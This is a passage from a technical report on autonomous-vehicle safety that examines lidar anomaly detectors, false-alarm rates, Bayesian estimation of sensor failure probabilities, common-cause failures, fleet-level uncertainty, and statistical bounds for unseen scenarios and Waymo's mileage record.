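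*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces REL. When both methods are set to detect 95% of unfamiliar points, REL wrongly flags a third as many familiar points as LIDO. LIDO has a higher average precision, so the points it scores as most anomalous are more likely to be real anomalies. REL may therefore work better with a lenient threshold that flags many points, and LIDO with a strict one that flags few.

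*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) starts from LIDO and uses images from eight cameras to adjust the lidar features. It limits each adjustment to 10% of the size of the original features, because average precision fell to 18% without a limit. The images contribute less than the table suggests, since retraining LIDO on STU data and adding a similar adjustment without images had already raised average precision from 27.5% to 33.0%. Giving the finished system images taken at least 25 metres away on the same drive lowered its result by less than one percentage point. The cameras therefore seem to supply general information about the surroundings more than a clear view of the object. ReinSeg outputs a single score, so it does not replace a cross-check between separate sensors.

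Even this system has a serious false-alarm problem. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,960 scans, in which 87,499 of about 194 million points were anomalous, or roughly 1 in 2,200. When set to detect 95% of the anomalous points, it also flagged 20.55 million normal ones. That averages about 10,500 false alarms and 42 correct ones per scan, so about 1 in 250 flagged points was anomalous.

### Grouping pixels and tracking objects

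A planner responds to objects, so the number of wrongly flagged pixels matters less than the number of false objects they form. Grouping neighbouring pixels can remove many false alarms, because those along a boundary tend to be thin or scattered. However, a minimum group size would also remove real hazards, since most objects in STU have fewer than 50 lidar points on average. Grouping also requires a fairly strict flagging threshold, because if the software flags 40% of a scan, many of those pixels will merge into large, meaningless groups.

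Grouping alone has not solved the problem. Nekrasov and colleagues counted an object as found only if a flagged group overlapped it by more than half. On the test sequences, the ensemble found 17% of the objects, and their published scores imply that about 8% of its groups were real objects. A simpler method, using the network's highest raw class score, found 26% of the objects, but only about 1% of its groups were real. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) scores whole candidate objects instead of separate pixels, but its method also mistakes some background for unknown objects.

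Tracking objects across frames helps when false alarms don't persist from one frame to the next. In a hypothetical example, a car passes 1,000 familiar objects and 10 unfamiliar ones. In each frame, the software flags 10% of the familiar objects and 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. If it raises an alarm only after flagging an object in three frames in a row, and the errors in each frame are independent, on average it raises about one false alarm and detects between eight and nine of the unfamiliar objects. About 90% of its alarms are then correct.

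Errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because a fence that looks odd in one frame will probably look odd in the next. If 50 of the familiar objects trigger the detector in every frame, tracking cannot remove these false alarms, and only about 15% of all alarms are correct. Waiting for two extra frames at ten frames per second also adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 camera method called DetSeg both detects whole objects and stabilises the detected regions over time.

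### Choosing a threshold

Developers can set a threshold to detect 95% of unfamiliar objects only on a benchmark, where those objects are already labelled. A car maker can use ordinary recordings to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable, but cannot use them to estimate how many unfamiliar objects the detector will miss.

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how often the software checks and what the car does after an alarm. A lidar that scans ten times per second makes 36,000 scans an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 scans is about three or four an hour. That might be acceptable if the car only checks again, but not if it brakes hard. Developers could use a low threshold for checking again and a higher one for braking.

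Flagging a fixed share of each scan is a poor rule for a car. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner flagged the 5% of pixels with the highest scores to draw their maps, although the results in their table do not depend on this choice. On a full scan of an empty, familiar road, this rule would still flag about 3,300 pixels. If an unfamiliar object filled 20% of the scan, the rule could flag at most a quarter of the object.

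A fixed threshold can also fail when conditions change. When Beemelmanns and colleagues made camera images progressively brighter, the feature densities of the detected objects moved steadily away from their usual values, so a threshold chosen in normal light might flag ordinary cars. These alarms can still be useful, because many at once suggest that the whole scene is unfamiliar, while a single alarm points to one object.

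### Known substitutes for unknown unknowns

Researchers cannot collect a test set of things that nobody has thought of, so they use substitutes, such as the outlier class in SemanticKITTI. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses similar categories from the same dataset to "emulate" unfamiliar objects. Researchers know what these categories contain and can compare methods on them before choosing one, which they cannot do with truly unanticipated objects.

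Leaving out a class also may not make it fully unfamiliar. In SemanticKITTI, the training scans can still contain rubbish bins even if training ignores their labels. Nekrasov and colleagues found that current methods react strongly to objects that were present but ignored in training, so they excluded such objects from STU's scoring. The SemanticKITTI results may therefore overstate how well methods detect objects that never appeared in training.

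The choice of substitute can reverse the ranking of methods. Mosco and colleagues inserted computer models of objects into nuScenes scans. With one object per scan, an ensemble had an average precision of 18% and LIDO 7%, whereas on STU the ensemble had 7% and LIDO 28%. The two tests used different lidars, training data and objects, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Developers can at least hold out several kinds of object in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average.

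All of these tests concern unfamiliar objects, and STU excludes collisions and unexpected driver behaviour by design. A detector could pass them all and still fail to flag an unusual scene made up of familiar objects, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

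## Turning epistemic uncertainty into a probability of failure

An anomaly alarm or disagreement within an ensemble concerns one scene. To decide whether a car is safe enough to release, developers need the probability that it will fail over many scenes, which depends on rates they know only roughly. They can turn this uncertainty into a single probability of failure by averaging over the rates they consider possible. This average is enough for a single encounter, but it can be misleading for a fleet, because one unknown fact may affect every car.

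### Averaging over an unknown miss rate

Before testing a sensor, developers choose a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each miss rate the sensor might have. After the test, they multiply each rate's probability by the chance of getting that test result at that rate, then rescale the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. To get a single probability of failure, they average the possible rates, weighting each by its posterior probability.

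In an invented example, a sensor misses 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and the developers consider the three rates equally likely. The average miss rate is 37 in 10,000. The sensor then misses none of 1,000 pedestrians. The chance of this result is 0.004% at the highest rate, 37% at the middle one and 90% at the lowest, so the posterior probabilities of the three rates are almost zero, 29% and 71%. Weighted by these probabilities, the average miss rate falls to 3.6 in 10,000.

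A real miss rate can be any number $p$ from 0 to 1, so the sum becomes an integral. If $f(p \mid D)$ is the posterior density after the test results $D$, the probability of a miss at the next encounter is

$$P(\text{miss} \mid D) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p \mid D)\, dp .$$

Here $p$ expresses the aleatory uncertainty about each encounter, and $f$ expresses the epistemic uncertainty about the rate. For $k$ misses in $n$ encounters, and a prior under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, the integral equals $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Werling and colleagues consider this prior generally conservative because it implies an average miss rate of one half before any test. They warn against careless use of the raw share of misses, $k/n$, which would be zero for a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters. For failures per hour they use $(k+1)/T$, so 2,000 hours of lane keeping without a failure give an estimate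 of one failure per 2,000 hours.

### Three sensors and one vote

Werling and colleagues apply the averaged rates to a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so one faulty sensor can neither prevent braking nor cause it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Their averaged miss rates are $p_1 = 1/1002$, $p_2 = 2/1002$ and $p_3 = 3/1002$. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the next pedestrian is

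$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The last term is there because the first three count a miss by all three sensors three times.

Ignoring the epistemic uncertainty and using the raw shares of misses (0, 1 and 2 in 1,000) would give a failure probability of 2 in a million, less than a fifth of the averaged figure.

Developers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, compared with 1,000 when they test the sensors separately. This reduction matters because the permitted failure rates can be very low. In another of Werling and colleagues' examples, the limit is 5 failures in 10 million demands, which would take about 2 million failure-free trials of the whole system. With three independent sensors, about 2,450 encounters without any misses would be enough.

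Nearly all of this reduction comes from assuming independence. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the 1,000 encounters, the vote never failed, and applying the averaging formula directly to the vote gives a failure probability of 1/1002. Assuming independence gives a probability about 90 times lower from the same encounters. Without any assumption about how misses coincide, the three averaged rates allow any failure probability from zero to 3/1002. The upper limit applies if every miss by the first two sensors coincides with a miss by the third.

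Werling and colleagues assume independence as a first approximation for three reasons. The sensors work on different physical principles, the developers train each sensor's network on a separate dataset, and they check the shared training and evaluation tools for errors that could affect all three networks.

### Fog and other common causes

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where each sensor misses half of the pedestrians (an invented figure). Even if the sensors fail independently in the fog, at least two of them miss the pedestrian half the time. Fog alone therefore adds 5 in 10,000 to the failure probability, which is more than 45 times the original estimate.

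The separate sensor tests would hardly reveal this. Fog raises each sensor's miss rate by only 5 in 10,000, which is easy to overlook beside estimates of 1 to 3 in 1,000. There is also a 37% chance that 1,000 random encounters include no fog.

Other shared causes of failure are less obvious. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, according to Werling and colleagues. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to occur when the car needs more room to stop. If the steering control fails and the fallback relies on braking, a slippery road can make the fallback fail too.

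Using different types of sensor reduces these dependencies but cannot eliminate them. Werling and colleagues therefore split the test data by common cause, estimate separate failure rates for each condition $c$, and combine them:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c).$$

Splitting the data by condition leaves few tests for rare conditions. With no fog tests, the averaging formula gives each sensor a miss rate of one half in fog. The vote then fails in half of the foggy encounters, which again adds 5 in 10,000 to the overall probability of failure.

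How the developers can lower this estimate depends on how much they have already tested in fog. If thousands of fog tests have shown that the sensors miss half of the pedestrians, more tests will not lower the estimate, and the developers need better sensors or a design domain that excludes fog. If they have never tested in fog, 100 encounters on a foggy test track without a miss would lower each sensor's averaged miss rate to 1/102 and fog's contribution to about 3 in 10 million. The latter figure still depends on the sensors failing independently in fog, which is doubtful because thicker fog makes all of them worse.

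Reliability engineers also have simpler models of common failures, such as the beta-factor model, which treats a fixed share of each component's failures as failures of all the components at once. If the share is 1% and a typical sensor misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000, common failures alone contribute 2 misses in 100,000, nearly twice the independent estimate for the vote. Werling and colleagues point out that such a share is difficult to estimate from rare failures. Three misses in a whole test are certainly too few to distinguish a share of 1% from one of 20%.

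Uncertainty about a failure rate can make failures dependent even without a physical common cause. Suppose two sensors of the same type have the same unknown miss rate $p$, and one has missed none of 1,000 pedestrians. If the developers knew $p$, they could treat the misses as independent. Because they don't, the probability that both sensors miss the next pedestrian is the average of $p^2$, which is $2/(1002 \times 1003)$, or about 2 in a million. Multiplying the two average rates gives about half that. A miss by the first sensor is evidence that the rate is high, which makes a miss by the second more likely. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn about this kind of dependence, which engineers may overlook if they model epistemic uncertainty as aleatory.

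### The same average over a whole fleet

The effect is much larger when a whole fleet runs the same software. In another invented example, the developers believe there is a 10% chance that their software has a flaw that causes one miss per 10,000 encounters. Without the flaw, it never misses. The expected rate is therefore one miss per 100,000 encounters. In a second fleet, there is no uncertainty about a flaw, and each encounter has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a miss.

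| | Uncertain flaw in every car | Independent random misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a miss at the first encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected misses in a million encounters | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of no misses in a million encounters | About 90% | 0.005% |
| Probability of more than 50 misses | About 10% | Practically zero |
| Probability of a miss at the next encounter after one miss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

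The expected number of misses in the first fleet is ten, but the fleet will almost certainly have either none or about 100, so nobody will observe its rate of "one miss per 100,000". Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, explain that a failure probability can be either the average number of failures in a group of similar structures or a degree of belief that depends on a model and the available observations. The second fleet's figure has both meanings, but the first fleet's is only a degree of belief.

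If the developers care only about the expected number of misses, the two fleets are equally safe. But an insurer with enough money for 30 misses could almost certainly cover the second fleet's misses, and would have a 10% chance of running out of money with the first.

The fleets also differ in how much the developers can learn from a limited release. In the first fleet, 50,000 encounters without a miss would lower the probability of the flaw from 10% to below 0.1%, while a single miss would prove that the flaw exists. If the manufacturer stopped every car after the first miss and repaired the software, the expected number of misses in the million encounters would fall from 10 to about 0.1. Stopping the second fleet would only postpone the misses, because it has no flaw to repair. The benefit for the first fleet depends on somebody noticing the first miss, which might not happen if the pedestrian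 was unhurt.

### Keeping the two layers apart

Developers who need this information can keep the distribution of possible failure rates instead of just its average. They can do this with a two-level Bayesian model, whose outer level represents epistemic uncertainty and whose inner level represents aleatory uncertainty, like the nested loops in the reactor-weld simulation. For the uncertain flaw, about 90% of the failure probabilities the model produces would be zero and about 10% would be 1 in 10,000.

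The outer level should contain the unknown parameters of a distribution, and the inner level should contain the quantity that varies from case to case. Otherwise the bounds depend on how the variables are labelled, as they did for the weld. According to the University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, such bounds measure how sensitive the result is to the variables in the outer level, not how well anyone knows the failure probability. In a driving simulation, the unknown share of pedestrians who wear dark coats therefore belongs in the outer level, and whether a particular pedestrian wears one belongs in the inner level.

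A two-level model still needs a probability for each possible parameter value, and developers may have no basis for one. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car that weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without further information, they see no logical justification for treating some weights as more likely than others. Suppose the brakes slow a 1,000-kilogram car at 7 metres per second squared. With the same braking force, cars in this weight range need between 27 and 30 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A planner that has to avoid a collision at any of these weights can use a stopping distance of 30 metres without knowing how likely each weight is.

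A probability box, or p-box, extends intervals from single numbers to whole distributions. For each value, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a quantity is at or below that value. Some p-boxes allow any distribution between the limits. Others fix the type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and give intervals for its mean and standard deviation. Both kinds produce an interval for the failure probability but don't indicate which values inside it are more likely.

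Li and colleagues, the structural engineers who treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure, compare several methods on one small problem. A structure fails when its load exceeds its strength. The strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The same numbers could describe a car that detects obstacles at 50 metres on average, needs 20 metres on average to stop, and collides when the stopping distance is longer. If both distributions are Gaussian and all four parameters are exactly right, the failure probability is

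$$P_f = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{10^2+4^2}}\right) \approx 0.0027,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

For the p-box, Li and colleagues let the means range from 45 to 55 and from 18 to 22, and the standard deviations from 9 to 11 and from 3 to 5. The failure probability then lies between about 0.005% and 3%, which they consider too wide for a meaningful analysis. Their upper limit for the Gaussian version, 2.76%, is slightly too low because they searched a million random combinations of parameters and missed the worst one the intervals allow, which gives 2.85%. The difference is small here, but a safety limit found by random sampling will generally understate the worst-case risk.

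In the two-level model, each of the four parameters has a prior distribution with a standard deviation equal to 20% of its mean. The average failure probability was 2.2%, about eight times the original 0.27%. Averaging raises the figure because unfavourable parameters increase the failure probability by much more than favourable ones reduce it. However, this prior covers a much wider range than the p-box. If all values within the p-box's intervals were equally likely, the average would be about 0.4%, so the eightfold increase comes more from the choice of inputs than from the choice of method.

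Li and colleagues then updated the two-level model with five measurements of strength and load. The standard deviation of the failure probability, relative to its mean, fell by 63%. They conclude that the epistemic uncertainty decreased and that the 95% interval narrowed. In absolute terms, however, the interval widened, from between almost 0% and 16% to between 0.4% and 24%. The measured strengths were lower than expected and the loads higher, so the estimated probability of failure rose. More tests of a self-driving car will sometimes have the same effect, so a smaller relative uncertainty is not evidence that the car is safer.

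Evidence theory, developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets developers assign probability to a whole range without dividing it among the values inside. Aven and Zio (2010) list it among the alternatives to ordinary probability for risk assessments. Suppose developers give a weight of 0.6 to evidence that a failure rate is between 0 and 10 in a million, and 0.4 to evidence that it is between 10 and 100 in a million. The lowest average consistent with both is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$ in a million, and the highest is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 100 = 46$ in a million. If each range narrowed to a single value, the two limits would meet at an ordinary average.

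| Method | Inputs | Output | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A prior and test results | One failure probability | The decision depends on expected harm |
| Two-level Bayesian model | A prior and test results for the outer level, random variation for the inner one | A distribution of failure probabilities | Developers will collect more data, or many cars share the same unknown rate |
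| Probability box | Limits on distributions or their parameters | A lowest and a highest failure probability | Data are scarce and the worst case matters most |
| Evidence theory | Weights on ranges or sets of possibilities | A lower and an upper probability | Experts can defend ranges but not exact values |

Li and colleagues suggest starting with a p-box and moving to a two-level model if the interval for the failure probability is too wide for the decision. Before switching, engineers can repeat the p-box calculation with progressively narrower input intervals, a process that Li and colleagues formalise with fuzzy sets. If the highest failure probability barely changes, and the decision depends only on that figure, more data would help little. If it falls sharply, more data may be worth collecting. Bayesian models have a built-in rule for learning from the new data, but p-boxes do not.

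### Whether engineers need the distinction

Werling and colleagues call the distinction "not crucial," but Li and colleagues argue that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can bias an analysis and lead people to misinterpret its results.

The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Li and colleagues mainly recommend not calculating reliability from aleatory uncertainty alone when epistemic uncertainty is also present. Werling and colleagues follow this advice for failure rates by using $(k+1)/(n+2)$ instead of the raw share. They ignore epistemic uncertainty mainly for quantities such as the car's speed in traffic, for which a fleet supplies many samples. The remaining disagreement is about whether one averaged number is enough for a decision.

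The average probability of failure is enough if the decision depends only on expected harm, which is how Werling and colleagues define risk. The review panel on earthquake hazards supports this view in its National Academies Press chapter. An analyst can calculate the average without correctly labeling each uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic, as long as the total includes all of them. However, the panel accepts relying on the present average alone only if it is likely to stay the same for the life of the project, which the building owner in the panel's example could not assume.

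A car maker can expect the average to change because its fleet produces new evidence every day, which favours Li and colleagues' position. Werling and colleagues' own safety process also seems to rely on the distinction more than their remark implies. It includes a team that works around the clock to examine every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet, as well as criteria for shutting the system down on road sections with unexpected clusters of incidents. Such a team is worth paying for mainly because the release estimate reflects ignorance that the fleet's experience can reduce.

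Keeping the levels apart also makes it harder to misread a margin of error. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a simulation gives an injury probability of 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus 1.1. That margin arises only because the simulation was limited to 100,000 cases. Running a million would cut it by about two thirds without adding any knowledge about the sensors. A manager could easily mistake the margin for the full uncertainty about the injury probability.

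Part of the dispute is an older one about probability itself. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* attributes to Bayesians the claim that a single probability distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an opposing view among engineers, who would use probability for aleatory uncertainty but perhaps another method for epistemic uncertainty, to avoid confusing ignorance with variation. The two fleets suggest a compromise for car makers. If the developers can defend a single distribution over possible failure rates, it is adequate as long as they keep the whole distribution and not just its average. If they can't, reporting an interval is more honest.

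### What the conversion requires

The average covers only the possibilities someone has listed. If nobody lists fog as a common cause, the calculation treats the sensors as independent and gives 1.1 in 100,000, with no sign that anything is missing. Developers can reserve some probability for objects or conditions they have not listed, but the sensor tests do not determine how much.

The developers also have to defend their prior. After many tests, the choice can matter fairly little. A common alternative gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and leads to $(k+\tfrac{1}{2})/(n+1)$. It lowers the failure probability of the three-sensor vote from about 11 to 6 in a million.

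For rare flaws, the result can depend almost entirely on the prior. If developers begin with a 10% belief in the possible flaw discussed earlier, which causes one miss per 10,000 encounters, then 1,000 encounters without a miss reduce that belief only to 9.1%. A team that began at 1% would end at 0.9%, so the two teams' averaged miss rates would still differ by about a factor of ten. A safety case that relied on either number would need to explain where the prior came from and show whether using the other would change the decision.

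Finally, the mix of encounters in the tests has to match the mix on the road. Suppose that half-hidden pedestrians make up 5% of pedestrian encounters in traffic but only 1% in the tests, and that a sensor misses 2% of them and 0.05% of all other pedestrians. The overall miss rate would be about 7 in 10,000 in the tests but about 15 in 10,000 on the road. Running ten times as many tests with the same mix would make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. If they know the proportion of half-hidden pedestrians on the road, they can correct the figure by calculating the two miss rates separately and weighting them by that proportion.

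Werling and colleagues do something similar for a rare scenario in which a vehicle partly blocks the lane. They fit a distribution to data from customers' cars, including speed and the other vehicle's position and angle, then draw the settings for 1,000 test-track trials from it. Customers' cars with older sensors can supply these data, but the trials need the new sensors, because old ones give little information about how well the new ones detect obstacles. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting developers' access to the final test data. If developers adjusted a network until it handled the same 1,000 encounters well, its miss rate in those encounters would probably be lower than on the road.

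## Estimating the risk from situations not yet encountered

A calculated failure probability covers only the possibilities that developers have listed, so they also have to look for dangerous situations missing from the list and estimate how often a car will encounter the ones they don't find.

Gansch and Adee group the ways of handling uncertainty into prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. Prevention avoids an uncertainty, for example by narrowing the design domain. Removal reduces it through analysis before release and observation afterwards. Tolerance keeps the car safe despite it, for example with overlapping sensors. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left, which developers need to know before they release the car.

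Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, because it makes other measures unnecessary. They favour observation after release for dealing with unknown unknowns. They expect little from tolerance, since developers can design a car using only what they know. That seems a little pessimistic, because a car that stops for any solid obstacle can cope with a delivery robot that its developers didn't anticipate.

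### Searching before and after release

The search usually begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers examine how each of a system's functions could cause harm. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating epistemic uncertainty into the safety assurance of socio-technical systems*, argue that existing techniques tend to ignore unknown uncertainties. They compiled a list of accident causes for analysts to check their work against, and built it into STPA, an established method of hazard analysis. The list can remind engineers of known causes, but it omits any that nobody has identified yet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticize industry standards more broadly for concentrating on specifically identified hazards when a driverless car operates in an open world.

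Simulation lets developers search far more situations than they could think through. Fraunhofer IKS is developing a tool that models a car's components during design, propagates uncertainty through them and identifies situations with many possible outcomes. Kodiak, a self-driving software developer, describes an in-house program that searches for situations likely to end in a collision and passes its findings to a risk model. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, also estimate how likely the dangerous events are, since a list of simulated crashes doesn't give a rate.

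Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that simulators and closed test tracks test only what somebody has thought of. This is true of individual objects and conditions, but less so of their combinations. A simulator with 20 kinds of object, 10 kinds of weather, 10 lighting conditions and 50 road layouts can produce 100,000 combinations, most of which no engineer has ever considered. Running them could reveal that the car fails at dusk beside a parked van when the pedestrian wears a dark coat, but could not test its response to a delivery robot unless somebody had added one to the simulator's library. The choice of test method matters even when the objects and conditions are known. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared existing methods and found that many fail to be both effective and valid.

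Driving on real roads can reveal new ingredients of traffic situations. Koopman considers it good for finding the "easy" cases, but expensive and potentially dangerous. A released fleet drives much further than test cars do. In an introduction for the research network ETN-SAS, Adee expects developers to discover some kinds of road user only after release.

Some of the problems that a fleet reveals are not unknown unknowns. According to *Data*, a news article about Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, the company paused freeway service there and in other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo's engineers knew that road works exist, so the gap was probably in the details of how the car handled them.

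Monitoring also depends on what the cars record. If the software confidently labels a horse-drawn carriage as a car and passes it without trouble, the log may contain nothing unusual. Outsiders have even less information. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, warns that current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

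### From a surprise to a rate

Suppose a car brakes late for a delivery robot, and the developers want to add delivery robots to their risk calculation. They first have to define the new type of scenario. "A low, wheeled object moving on its own near the road" is a more useful definition than "a white delivery robot on Elm Street" because it covers other objects that might cause the same failure.

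They then search old recordings for other examples and find four in 10 million kilometres. They should leave out the drive that prompted the search, since it would contain a robot however rare robots are. Averaging over the unknown rate gives about $(4+1)/10$ million, or five encounters per 10 million kilometres. On a test track, the car detects the robot too late in 3 of 100 trials. Averaging over the unknown failure probability gives 4/102, or about 4%. Multiplying the encounter rate by this probability gives about two failures per 100 million kilometres.

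Adee suggests that developers base the decision to model a newly discovered object on how often it occurs and how much the system needs a model of it. Frequency alone would be a poor guide because a rare object that the car fails to avoid can deserve more attention than a common one that it passes safely.

### When nothing has happened yet

If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

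$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate could be higher, but then the developers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no events.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths on the road. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate, a fleet would have to drive

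$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Less serious harm takes much less driving to assess. The human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles corresponds to only about 4 million miles without an injury.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if the fleet has no deaths. If the fleet's true death rate equalled that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap".

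When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. On 29 October 2026, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) quoted the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, as saying that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles.

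Waymo has now driven more than 275 million miles, but its record doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's condition because it includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. This death counts regardless of fault because the human rate also includes such deaths. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. For 300 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. Any further deaths would raise the bound. Waymo also does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

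The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With 3 crashes, even the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the benchmark. Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The result also reflects any unfamiliar situations the cars met, including those no one had listed.

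The result applies to the next 100 million miles only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same. According to an article from the University of York, developers have to start counting again whenever they change the function or its environment. Taken literally, this rule would discard almost all of a fleet's history, even though most updates leave most of the software unchanged. But if a completely new perception system has driven only 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

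An event that affects a whole city affects every car there at once, so the miles those cars drive are not independent trials. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman asks what happens when every traffic light fails at once. If 98% of cars respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 has 20 cars in trouble at the same time. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles in five cities over four years and never experiences a major earthquake. That is 20 city-years without an earthquake, so the upper bound on the earthquake rate is 15% per city per year, regardless of the number of cars.

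### Counting the types seen only once

Developers who keep meeting new situations can estimate how much is still missing by counting the types they have seen exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which owes its name to the statistician I. J. Good and to Alan Turing. If a log contains $n$ unusual events and $N_1$ of them belong to types that appear only once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

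In a hypothetical log of 10,000 unusual events, 120 belong to types that appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event belongs to a new type is about $120/10{,}000 = 1.2\%$.

To see why, suppose we remove one event from the log at random and check whether its type still appears among the other 9,999. It does unless the event is one of the 120 whose type occurs only once, so the removed event would be new 1.2% of the time. The next event should be new at nearly the same rate, if it comes from the same source as the others.

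The estimate depends heavily on how the developers define a type. If they log "man carrying a mirror" and "woman carrying a mirror" separately, both may be types seen once. Combining them into a broader type, "person carrying a reflective object", would remove two from the count of types seen once. The estimate is 100% if types are so narrow that every event is unique and zero if there is only one type, "something unusual", and neither figure is useful. A sensible rule is to put two events in the same type if the car needs the same ability to handle both.

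It also requires stable conditions, so a log from Phoenix in summer gives no estimate for Boston in winter. Even within one city, repeated sightings can distort the estimate. If ten cars pass the same carnival parade, they log ten events, and the parade looks like a familiar type although it happened once. Counting separate occasions instead of sightings would be safer. If the 10,000 events came from 8,000 occasions, and 300 types appeared on only one of them, the estimate would be 3.75% per occasion. The estimate also leaves out any unusual event that the run-time novelty alarms miss, because it never enters the log.

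### Have all scenarios been tested?

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) look for a rule for when to stop collecting scenarios. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many random stickers a collector needs to complete an album when some stickers are rarer than others. Here the stickers are types of scenario, such as a lane change or a vehicle cutting in. Hauer and colleagues add one hypothetical type that nobody has seen, choose a probability for it, and simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once.

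In one invented motorway example, developers have recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. If a missing type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the developers need 46,561 recordings, according to the simulation, to have a 99% probability of recording every type, so they can stop recording. If the missing type makes up 1 in 100,000, they need roughly ten times as many and have to continue.

The number of known types hardly affects these results, because by the time the rarest type appears, the others have nearly always appeared too. The method then reduces to the zero-event formula. With 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in that formula becomes 4.6, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 recordings. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives about 460,000. Hauer and colleagues report figures close to this for their two city examples but about 513,000 for this motorway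 example, which seems too high.

The developers' conclusion that there is a 99% probability that no such type exists is also too strong. The calculation shows that they would have had a 99% chance of seeing such a type if it existed. If they were 90% sure beforehand that one existed, they should still give it a probability of about 8% after not seeing it.

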